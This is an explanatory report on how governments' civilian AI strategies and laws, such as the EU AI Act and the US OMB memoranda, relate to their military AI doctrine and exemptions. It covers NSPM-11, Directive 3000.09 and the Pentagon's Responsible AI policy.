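# Civilian AI Strategies and Military AI Doctrine Within the Same Governments

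## National AI strategies, defence AI strategies and how to compare them

A national AI strategy is a government's public plan for artificial intelligence across the economy and the civilian agencies. A defence AI strategy is a defence ministry's plan for adopting AI in the armed forces. Many governments now have both, usually from different ministries. The two kinds of strategy address many of the same questions, such as what counts as safe, who tests a system and how much control people keep over it, but often differ on them.

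The United States issued a civilian AI policy and a defence one within four days in June 2026. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to voluntarily submit their advanced models for government testing. Companies would hand over a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. A Reuters story in the Miami Herald attributed the request to rising security fears in Washington about powerful new systems. On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders the military and intelligence agencies to make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, broadly available to their staff "without delay".

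The two papers do not contradict each other, because the order concerns companies that are about to release a model and the memorandum concerns agencies that want to use one. But the memorandum does not mention the voluntary tests. In it, the White House directs the defence secretary, working through the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence to write test methods for national security.

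### The papers and how far each binds

A prime minister's office, or a ministry for industry, science or digital affairs, normally issues the national strategy. It is a statement of intent that guides budgets and companies' expectations, but nobody can take a government to court for failing to follow it. A defence AI strategy covers a narrower field and has the same weak legal standing. The *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), list what a state gains by writing one: clearer responsibilities, a basis for spending, public oversight, and some reassurance for other states about its intentions. Few states had written one when UNIDIR published the draft. Most national AI strategies left defence out or barely mentioned it, a handful gave it a section, and fewer still dealt only with defence.

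Civilian and military AI strategies are not always separate. The German Marshall Fund notes in *From Divergence to Cooperation* that the US AI Action Plan of July 2025, a national strategy, includes recommendations for the armed forces, while the comparable EU plans make no specific recommendations on defence AI.

A military directive is a standing order from the leadership of a defence ministry to everyone who works there. The term has a different meaning in the EU, where a directive is a law that member states must put into effect. Most arguments about military AI centre on the American directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the current text dates from January 2023. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designers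 to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not cover mines, unguided munitions or autonomous systems that are not weapons. A language model that only drafts intelligence summaries therefore falls outside it, even if an officer uses a summary to pick a target.

Officers must obey a directive, but the secretary can rewrite it. Congress has limited control over Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that the department must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, give its reasons, and report to them every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Congress has passed no law on the department's use of AI models or on how reliable those models must be. Presidential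 memoranda are no more durable. NSPM-11 cancelled the Biden administration's equivalent, National Security Memorandum 25, in a single sentence, and it gives outsiders no right they could enforce in court.

Doctrine is the armed forces' authoritative guidance on how to fight. Military staffs write it, commanders may depart from it when they can justify doing so, and some of it is secret. People outside the armed forces often use the word more broadly, for any military AI policy.

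Procurement records document purchases through tenders, contract notices and budget lines. The underlying contract binds buyer and seller. These records are useful for comparison because they link a ministry to a particular product. For example, *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a €50 million contract that France's defence procurement agency signed with Airbus to put AI into the forces' weapons, communications and cybersecurity systems. Public notices usually give a price and a purpose, but much less often the terms of use.

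International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, takes precedence over all the military papers. It consists mainly of the Geneva Conventions, their protocols and customary rules. Forces must distinguish fighters from civilians, and they may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage. This law binds a state even if its AI strategy doesn't mention it or its defence ministry has no AI rules. States broadly accept that the law applies to military AI, but UNIDIR notes that they have reached no consensus on how.

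### The paired documents

The table sets each government's main civilian papers beside its main military ones. "Intent" marks a plan or strategy without legal force. "Internal" marks a rule that binds officials or soldiers but gives outsiders no legal claim.

| Government | Civilian paper | Force | Military paper | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI Action Plan (White House, July 2025); memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI (Office of Management and Budget, April 2025) | Intent; internal | AI Acceleration Strategy (Department of Defense, January 2026); Directive 3000.09 (Department of Defense, January 2023); NSPM-11 (President, June 2026) | Intent; internal; internal |
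| United Kingdom | AI Opportunities Action Plan (science and technology department, January 2025) | Intent | Defence AI Strategy (Ministry of Defence, June 2022); Joint Service Publication 936 (Ministry of Defence, November 2024) | Intent; internal |
| European Union | AI Act (Parliament and Council, 2024); AI Continent Action Plan (Commission, April 2025) | Law; intent | White paper on European defence (Commission and High Representative, March 2025) | Intent |
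| France | National AI strategy (government, 2018, with later phases); EU AI Act | Intent; law | AI Task Force report (Ministry of Armed Forces, September 2019) | Intent |
| Germany | AI strategy (federal government, 2018, updated 2020); EU AI Act | Intent; law | Position paper on AI in land forces (Army, 2019) | Advisory |
| China | New Generation AI Development Plan (State Council, July 2017) | Instruction to state bodies | Position paper on military AI (foreign ministry, December 2021) | Diplomatic statement |
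| Japan | AI Promotion Act (Diet, May 2025); AI Basic Plan (Cabinet, December 2025) | Law without penalties; intent | Basic policy on the use of AI (Ministry of Defense, July 2024) | Internal |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act (National Assembly, in force January 2026) | Law | Defence Innovation 4.0 (Ministry of National Defense, March 2023) | Intent |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines (electronics and IT ministry, November 2025) | Voluntary | Evaluating Trustworthy AI framework (Ministry of Defence, October 2024) | Internal guidance |
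| Israel | Policy on AI regulation and ethics (innovation ministry, December 2023) | Guidance to regulators | No full strategy in public; statements by the armed forces | None |
| Australia | National AI Plan (industry department, December 2025) | Intent | A Method for Ethical AI in Defence (defence science agency, 2021) | Technical report |

The American entries are current as of early December 2026. For the other rows, the dates of issue are more certain than whether the papers are still in force. Governments seldom repeal a strategy; they publish a new one and stop citing the old one. Some of the older entries, such as Germany's strategy, China's plan and South Korea's defence programme, may already have been superseded. Sources also differ on some dates. For example, *Code, Command, and Conflict*, the Belfer Center's report of a Harvard study group on military AI, lists China's position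 paper under 2022.

Every statute in the table is in a civilian column. The EU, Japan and South Korea have legislated on AI, but none of them has passed a law on military AI. The strongest military entries are internal orders, which the minister or president who gave them can withdraw, so outside the law of armed conflict a military AI rule generally lasts as long as the government of the day wants it to. The military papers are no weaker in daily use, however. A British officer risks more by ignoring a Joint Service Publication than a British company does by ignoring the AI Opportunities Action Plan.

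Among the countries with a military paper, Australia's row has the least in it. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, sets out the American, British and NATO wordings on human control, and its title implies that Australia has not yet chosen its own.

### Three kinds of gap

Two papers from one government can differ in ways that call for different evidence, so it helps to have separate names for them.

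An exemption gap exists where a civilian rule explicitly excludes defence. For example, Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military purposes. The Belfer Center singles out this exclusion as a limit on the most significant multilateral AI rules so far.

A standard gap is a case where civilian and defence policy both have a rule on the same matter, but the rules differ in content or strength. For example, American civilian agencies must be able to step in when high-impact AI affects the public, whereas Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate" human judgment without specifying a level.

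A practice gap is a difference between a government's published commitment and its procurement or operations. For example, a ministry would have a practice gap if it promised that an operator would approve every strike and then bought a munition designed to find and attack targets by itself.

An exemption gap shows only that the civilian rule does not cover some military uses. The military may have a stricter rule of its own, a looser one or none, so a comparison requires reading the military paper as well. When both rules exist, governments sometimes specify how closely they should agree. In NSPM-11, the White House called for a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, one that should "maximize consistency" with civilian rules such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". That qualifier allows a standard gap of almost any size.

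Users can also keep a weapon under tighter human control than its design requires. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", meaning someone who supervises and can intervene. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to engage each target. If so, the marketing suggests more autonomy than users allow the drone.

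### What silence proves

Published documents are a more complete record of civilian AI rules than of military ones. A civilian rule has to be public to work, because companies and agencies cannot follow a rule they have not seen. If a national strategy and the laws around it do not cover a matter, there is probably no civilian rule on it. A defence ministry, however, can write a detailed rule and train people to follow it without publishing it.

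Governments deliberately choose whether to publish or classify their defence AI strategies. UNIDIR includes this decision as a separate step in drafting a strategy. In NSPM-11, the White House ordered a classified annex within 90 days and called for the new military test methods to be published only "where appropriate".

The American record on autonomous weapons shows how little an outsider can infer. Just Security finds that, on a natural reading of Directive 3000.09, the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no report contradicts that. But the Pentagon has never said so directly. When a reporter asked about the directive's review process, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on it "with regard to any particular weapon system". Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop (2026) still described the department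 as largely unforthcoming. The absence of an announced approval is equally consistent with no approval and with a secret one.

The rewrite of the directive raises the same problem. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that Trump gave the Pentagon until early September 2026 to finish it, and no revised text appears to be public three months after that date. The department may be late, or it may have finished and told only the defence committees, since the duty to notify them does not extend to the public. In such cases "no published rule" is safer wording than "no rule", especially for China and Israel, whose armed forces publish less.

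### Why both sets of papers now concern the same products

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Satellite navigation and machine tools are old examples. AI has always been dual-use in principle, but in practice military and civilian software used to be separate products. Around 1990, for example, the US military built DART, a tool for planning how to move people and supplies, which civilian regulators had no reason to consider.

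The Belfer Center traces the change to 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Developers could then train one model on a very broad range of material and adapt it to many tasks, some of them military. Because training such a model costs so much, a few private companies build most of them. Google, Meta and OpenAI at first barred military use but later dropped their bans, which meant smaller states could also license a capability they could not afford to develop.

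Armed forces have since made buying commercial models their normal route. Under NSPM-11, US agencies are to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and to build or customise their own where security or the mission rules that out. The White House also gave them 120 days to fix their procurement processes, with the stated aim of closing the gap between the AI available to the public and to national security staff. Grantland and colleagues report that France's defence ministry has a framework agreement with Mistral, a French company that also sells its models to businesses, and that the Chinese state arms maker Norinco showed a combat vehicle in 2025 that runs on DeepSeek, a model anyone can download. They also report that US forces used Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, in the operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, though the details remain unconfirmed.

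A single model can therefore be subject to a civilian testing scheme, a military directive and its maker's usage policy, which sets what customers may do with it. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to settle which of these prevails by instructing the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That requirement matters because it replaces the usage policies with the law, which places fewer limits on military uses.

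Some military AI systems have no civilian version. Examples are Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and attack enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, and the V2U, a Russian munition that can reportedly choose its own targets without a radio link. For weapons like these, the defence AI strategy is the only AI policy that applies.

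## Why civilian AI rules stop at the defence ministry

Most civilian AI rules do not cover the armed forces because they contain an explicit exemption. The EU excludes activities with a military purpose, the Council of Europe excludes national defence as a subject, and the United States excludes a legal category of computer system. How much is exempt depends on the wording, and each body had its own legal reason for the wording it chose.

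### "Exclusively" in the EU AI Act

The third paragraph of *Article 2* of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems "where and in so far" someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", "with or without modification".

The words "where and in so far" tie the exclusion to an activity, so the Act can apply to the same software for one customer and not for another. Placing a system on the market means offering it in the EU for the first time, for payment or free. Putting it into service covers first use, including by an organisation that built the system for itself, so the exclusion applies to software an army writes as well as software it buys. The words "with or without modification" extend the exclusion to commercial products that an army uses unchanged.

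The Act's military exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) complained that an earlier draft left it unclear whether the exclusion covered a company that developed a military product without a government order, or whether peacekeeping counted as a military purpose. The final wording resolves the question about companies but not the one about peacekeeping, because the Act does not define "military" or "defence".

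The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military purposes. *Recital 24*, a paragraph of the preamble that guides interpretation but creates no duties of its own, applies the word "exclusively" differently to sellers and users. A seller that offers one system for both military and civilian or police purposes must comply with the Act for that system. An army that uses the same system for military purposes has no duties under the Act, even if the maker designed it for civilians.

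The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) also apply the test of purpose rather than institution. A private firm is outside the Act when it runs live facial recognition for an intelligence agency. Police forces are covered even when they guard against threats to public security, and so are Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the Act's meaning.

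### The division of powers in the EU treaties

The EU has only the powers that its members gave it by treaty. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Defence policy has its own treaty chapter, under which governments normally decide unanimously and cannot pass legislation. The AI Act is instead based mainly on the power to harmonise the internal market, and data protection powers support a few rules on police use of AI.

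In Recital 24, the EU's lawmakers also considered public international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities. For national security, they cited operational needs and existing national rules.

The EU treaties explain the national security exclusion better than the defence one. In 2009 the EU used its internal market power to pass two directives on defence goods, one on public purchasing and one on transfers between member states. It could arguably have used the same power to make companies document the military AI they sell. Leaving out that requirement was at least partly a political choice.

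Lawyers also dispute the national security exception. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that it conflicts with earlier EU case law. In its 2020 *Privacy International* judgment, the Court of Justice held that a state cannot avoid EU law simply by citing national security. The case concerned a British law that made telecoms companies hand bulk data to the intelligence agencies, and the Court found that EU privacy law still applied. The AI Act would exempt a private company doing comparable work for an agency. The article suggests that a future ruling might narrow the exception, and it expects other laws and the difficulty of separating national from public security to limit it in the meantime. The counterargument is that lawmakers may choose how far their own statute reaches, and they explicitly excluded national security from the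 AI Act.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024 and commits parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the convention, without limiting the exclusion to AI used exclusively for defence or setting any other test.

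The Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 puts national defence outside its remit, so the drafters of its AI convention had no mandate to cover it. The exclusion also applies to non-members that helped negotiate the convention, including the United States, Japan, Israel and Australia, although the statute does not bind them.

Article 3(2) of the Council of Europe's AI convention lets a party exempt activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights law. The convention's exclusion of national defence has no such condition, though human rights treaties and the law of armed conflict still bind armies.

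### National security systems in the United States

Two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, govern how federal agencies use and buy AI. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment, assess its effects, monitor it, ensure that people can intervene, and offer appeals. Agencies must stop using a system that does not comply. M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers purchasing and requires contracts to bar vendors from training their commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its consent.

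M-25-21 excludes any AI that serves as part of a "National Security System", and M-25-22 has a matching exclusion for purchases. Both rely on a definition in federal statute. According to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's note, the definition covers systems for intelligence, cryptology related to national security, command of military forces, weapons, or military and intelligence missions, plus systems classified in the interest of defence or foreign policy. The statute excludes routine business software, such as payroll and personnel systems, from the military and intelligence missions category.

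OMB memorandum M-25-21 covers the Department of Defense as an institution, because the legal definition of "agency" it uses includes the military departments. If the department used an unclassified AI tool to screen applicants for civilian jobs, the tool would be presumed high-impact and the minimum practices would apply, but they would not apply if it used the same model to summarise intelligence. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes attack or active defence that could cause significant injury, but the national security exclusion removes nearly all such cases for the armed forces.

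OMB exempts the whole defence department from the yearly public inventory of AI uses, including uses that M-25-21 covers. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), OMB tells other agencies to report a use when in doubt, unless it falls under a listed exclusion such as national security systems. Outsiders can therefore know that the job-screening tool would have to meet the standard, but they cannot find out whether it exists. The department must still publish a compliance plan and, where the law allows, summaries of any waivers.

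OMB has defended the exclusion of national security systems on legal grounds and rejected the changes that commenters wanted in the Biden-era version of the memorandum. OMB (2024) pointed out that Congress had kept the intelligence agencies outside the Advancing American AI Act, one of the statutes behind the rules, and had exempted the Department of Defense from the act's inventory. It added that national security systems have their own governance and strict cybersecurity controls, and that federal law limits which systems agencies can classify as such.

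The case for separate military AI rules depends on how good those rules are. In a footnote to M-25-21, OMB directs agencies to the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy, the intelligence community's ethics principles and Directive 3000.09. Only the directive is a standing order, and it covers only weapons. Of the three, only the strategy and the principles would apply to a classified system that ranks possible targets but leaves the firing to people. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats that "other policy" governs national security systems. M-25-21 still appears to be in force, since the White House cited it in NSPM-11 in June 2026.

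### The United Kingdom has nothing to exempt

Britain has no general AI statute, so its Ministry of Defence needs no exclusion from one. The ministry follows its own Joint Service Publication 936, while existing regulators apply principles to civilian AI under their existing powers.

General law still applies to the ministry's AI, sometimes with defence exceptions. The Data Protection Act 2018, for instance, lifts many duties where defence purposes require it. A soldier who objects to an automated personnel decision would have to rely on data protection, equality or employment law, because no AI statute gives a right to an explanation or to human review.

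If Parliament passed an AI act that did not mention defence, the act would probably not bind the Ministry of Defence. British courts presume that a statute does not bind the Crown, which includes government departments, unless Parliament says so or clearly implies it. In the EU, by contrast, the drafters had to exclude armies explicitly.

### One model, three customers and a return

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model and sells products built on it to a hospital, a border police force and an army in the same EU country. The company later makes a military version, which a civil protection agency adopts for rescue work.

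The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed most duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were late, but it did not change Article 2(3) of the AI Act. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that dates the Omnibus does not address stay the same.

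| Step | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| The model goes on sale | Developer: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, copyright policy, summary of training data. For the largest models, also evaluation, risk reduction and incident reports | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on sale at that date |
| Hospital uses it to read scans | Developer: risk management, data quality, records, human oversight, accuracy, conformity assessment. Hospital: follow instructions, supervise, monitor | 2 August 2028 |
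| Hospital uses it for emergency triage | The same | 2 December 2027 |
| Border police use it to score travellers for risk | The same, plus an assessment by the police of the effect on fundamental rights | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2030 for unchanged older systems |
| Army uses it for military purposes | None under the AI Act | No date |
| Civil protection agency uses the military version to dispatch rescuers | The same as for any other dispatch system, with the agency responsible | 2 December 2027 |

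All the civilian users must also respect the Act's bans, most of which have applied since 2 February 2025. The July amendments add two more, which apply from 2 December 2026, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with a chatbot, have generally applied since 2 August 2026.

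The hospital has two deadlines because an AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Software that reads scans is usually a medical device, and Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists medical devices among the regulated products with the later deadline. Emergency triage is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which has the earlier one. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where product law already protects people as well as the Act does, and it may then relax the overlapping duties for the scan-reading software. A system that only helps the hospital draft letters is not high-risk.

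A border force is a security service in the everyday sense, but border control is not a military purpose. *Cop out*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, lists some uses of AI that studies for the EU institutions have identified, such as spotting "irregular travelling patterns" in flight data and assigning asylum seekers to detention centres. Statewatch did not know of any in operation. All of them would fall within the Act unless a government could show that the purpose was exclusively national security.

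If the border force starts using a system before 2 December 2027 and nobody significantly changes the design afterwards, the high-risk duties do not apply until 2 August 2030. A system bought and put into use in November 2027 would therefore be free of those duties for more than two and a half years.

The Act places no duties on the army's own use, and even its bans do not apply there. But the company must still make the product compliant because it also sells it to civilians, so the army benefits from the testing and paperwork. That benefit does not extend to the military version, which the company supplies only to the army. The duties on the underlying model still apply, since they arise from its general sale. Article 2(3) refers to AI "systems", not "models", so it is unclear whether a model built only for an army would be exempt from those duties.

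It is also unclear whether everything an army does has a military purpose. The American definition treats routine personnel software as civilian, but the EU has no equivalent sentence, so software that sorts recruits' applications could count as either there.

When the civil protection agency takes over the military version, even temporarily, the system falls under the Act. Under Recital 24, whoever uses it for the new purpose must make sure that it complies, and the Commission expects them to check beforehand. The same would apply to the army if soldiers used the system for flood relief, since humanitarian work counts as a civilian purpose. If the change of purpose makes the system high-risk, the agency also becomes its legal "provider", with the duties of a manufacturer.

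This is the weakest point in the scheme, because the agency did not build the system and may know little about how it works. The July amendments address the general problem by requiring the original provider to give a new one its technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and allow access for testing. It can be fined if it refuses. The duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. More importantly, the company supplied the military version outside the Act, so it could argue that it was never legally a provider and owes the agency nothing. Some of the test data may also be classified. A careful agency would write the handover of documents into its contract.

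Supervision is divided the same way. The Commission's AI Office oversees the company's compliance for the police product because the company made both that product and the model. National authorities supervise the scan reader and the police force's own conduct. None of these bodies can inspect the army's military use of its copy.

### Twenty jurisdictions without their armies

Exclusions like these are also common outside the EU. South Korea's AI Basic Act, for example, does not cover AI used only for defence or national security. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent survey of such laws. It covers places that matter in AI policy but have no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Israel and Australia, with data as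 of 30 July 2026.

For each jurisdiction, the survey covered rules in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a full search found nothing, the researchers recorded a "confirmed absence" as a finding. However, they left out all defence and national security rules because those rules are often unpublished. Nobody can tell an unpublished rule from one that does not exist, so any count of defence rules would have been systematically incomplete.

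Schwab and colleagues had a sound reason not to count military rules in their survey, but the omission limits how far anyone can use the results. They found that only 22 per cent of the provisions they mapped were binding law, and that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Both findings cover only civilian rules, so they do not show whether the same governments bind their armed forces more or less tightly.

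That reason does not apply to the exclusion clauses, which are in published statutes. The researchers observe that exclusions like the EU's recur across the sample, but they do not report how many jurisdictions have one or how the wording varies. Someone could count the clauses and record their wording from public sources. The wording matters because "exclusively" in the EU's clause keeps a product with both military and civilian buyers inside the Act.

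## What each side means by safety

Civilian and defence officials both promise safe AI, but they tend to have different dangers in mind. In civilian policy, safety covers accidents that hurt the public, misuse by criminals or hostile states, violations of people's rights, and loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. A defence ministry worries first about a system that fails in use, injures its own side or ruins the mission. It also worries that an enemy will field better AI sooner, which civilian safety bodies seldom treat as a safety problem.

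The two meanings of safety often overlap. If targeting software mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, the army has an unreliable weapon and the passengers die. The meanings conflict when protecting the public takes time that the armed forces think they don't have, or requires a system that sometimes refuses its user's requests.

### Safety in the civilian plans

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) hardly uses the word "safety". In the introduction, three presidential advisers promise instead to keep American technology from being "misused or stolen by malicious actors" and to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks". The later chapters focus most on misuse. In them, the White House warns that the most powerful models might soon pose "novel national security risks", such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It puts CAISI, the Commerce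 Department's safety institute, in charge of testing for these risks with the models' developers.

US civilian policy on AI safety gives little space to rights. The White House told NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework. People who might be wronged by a federal AI system have to rely on the budget office's memorandum M-25-21 for protection, and it does not cover national security systems.

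Civilians also fear falling behind. The first sentence of this civilian plan describes a race for "global dominance" in AI, and the advisers wanted to remove regulation because it would slow the United States down.

On defence, the White House wrote that the United States "must aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" while keeping that use "secure and reliable". Both adjectives describe the system from its owner's point of view. In a chapter on research, the White House acknowledged that engineers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence or anywhere else "where lives are at stake". It asked the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to work with CAISI on understanding models' inner workings, controlling models and hardening them against attack. A breakthrough would serve both civilian and military users.

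Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 has similar priorities but a milder tone. Matt Clifford, the investor who wrote it, treated safety mainly as a condition of public trust, secured by sensible regulation and continued funding for the country's AI Safety Institute, and warned against letting safety hold back adoption. The plan has no chapter on the armed forces. A month later the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or free speech. The US government dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute that June. Civilian safety policy in both countries has therefore moved towards national security, and the biggest remaining difference between the civilian and military meanings of safety concerns violations of rights.

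### Responsible AI at the Pentagon

In February 2020, the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, which it called responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. People must exercise judgment and remain responsible for what a system does. The department must take deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias. Staff must understand how a system works and be able to audit it. Each system must have defined uses, within which the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness. People must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

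In June 2022 the department turned the principles into a list of tasks, the Responsible AI strategy. Its main argument was that commanders will not use a system they do not trust. In an October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, similarly described the goal as speeding up adoption while keeping to lawful and ethical principles. So even at its most cautious, the Pentagon valued safety partly because it would make adoption faster.

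Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed the earlier priorities in January 2026. In his strategy memorandum, he called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). An executive order had by then given the Department of Defense the name Department of War.

Hegseth did not define alignment. In AI research it means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend, and poor alignment is the usual explanation for how people might lose control of one. If Hegseth meant it that way, he treated a central concern of civilian safety research as a smaller risk than delay. He may have meant something looser, such as software that does not yet fit the department's needs. Either way, the memorandum contains no estimate of the two risks and no evidence for the ranking.

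Hegseth's ranking of speed above alignment has a serious argument behind it. An army that identifies targets and plans operations more slowly than its opponent loses people it could have saved, but those deaths are not counted as AI accidents, and a reviewer who delays a useful system gets no blame for them. Hegseth also wanted projects to improve by trial, with "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning". That works for planning software, where a bad output wastes an afternoon, but it works badly where one failure cannot be undone, as with a strike on the wrong building or an autonomous cyber tool that spreads beyond its target. Speed and alignment are also not simply alternatives, because a system that does not pursue its commander's goals provides little of the advantage that speed was supposed to bring. The ranking would be easier to defend if Hegseth had confined it to errors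 that people can catch and reverse.

The memorandum also redefines "Responsible AI", under a heading that rejects "Utopian Idealism" in favor of "Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth requires models to be free of ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and free of vendors' usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. The first requirement replaces the earlier concern about bias against people with one about bias in answers. The second, which he ordered written into contracts as "any lawful use", protects the user from the vendor. Neither has much to do with whether a system works or whom it might harm.

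Hegseth did not repeal the 2020 principles. He told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing guidance into line with the memorandum, and nine months later the GAO still described Responsible AI as the department's approach to safety and trustworthiness, built on those principles. The two versions now coexist. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the department sent its purchasing staff guidance in October on the newer version, covering "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

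The older version has had less support. The office responsible for it had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The department had reported 378 uses of AI by then. Officials told the auditors that weapons and other projects did not always follow the department's guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Hegseth's memorandum cannot explain all of this, because it was only about a month old when the auditors counted the empty posts, and the office had existed since 2022. The GAO recommended that the department settle who does what on Responsible AI and fix the staffing.

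### What NSPM-11 kept from NSM-25

President Joe Biden's administration had tried to bring the civilian meaning of safety into national security work. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, defines AI safety broadly, as reducing the harm to "individuals and society" that misuse, accidents, failures or unintended behaviour can cause. Biden told agencies to manage nine risks from their own use of AI. Some would worry any commander, such as poor performance, secrets leaking from a model and enemy tampering. Others concern the people the AI affects, including physical harm, loss of privacy and discrimination.

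Biden's staff also worried about delay, writing that without "responsible speed" the country risked losing ground to its competitors. The civilian safety institute would lead voluntary, unclassified tests of what commercial models could do if misused, while each agency would judge for itself whether a model suited its own national security work.

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set out the detailed rules and banned nine uses. When Trump replaced NSM-25 with NSPM-11, he also cancelled NSM-25's "associated guidance", including the framework. The table compares each ban with the closest wording in the new memorandum.

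| Banned by the 2024 framework | Nearest provision in NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| Profiling or tracking people solely because they exercise their constitutional rights | Partly kept: no "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" |
| Unlawfully suppressing free speech or the right to a lawyer | Speech kept; no mention of lawyers |
| Unlawfully disadvantaging people for their ethnicity, sex, religion or similar traits | General duty to respect civil liberties |
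| Inferring a person's emotions without a lawful and justified reason | None |
| Inferring religion, sexual orientation, politics or similar traits from biometric data alone | None |
| Estimating civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained staff in charge | General duty to test; commanders accountable |
| Making the final decision on a person's immigration status | None |
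| Issuing intelligence based solely on AI without a warning to the reader | None |
| Removing people from steps critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons | None |

Some of these losses change little. Discrimination that was already unlawful remains so, and Congress included a statement of policy favouring human control of nuclear weapons in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which still stands. The loss of the bans that went beyond existing law matters more. No statute obviously stops an intelligence agency from using software to guess someone's sexual orientation from their face, or requires it to warn readers that no analyst checked a report. The requirement on casualty estimates was the most specific protection for foreign civilians in either memorandum.

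The framework also had a second tier, "high-impact" uses, which agencies could adopt only after extra checks. These included identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military action, labelling someone a suspected terrorist, handling materials that could accidentally become a biological or chemical weapon, and releasing malicious software that rewrites its own code without human oversight. An agency had to drop a system if its benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" its risks. It also had to test the system in realistic conditions, look for discriminatory errors, train operators not to rely on it too much, and let staff report unsafe uses.

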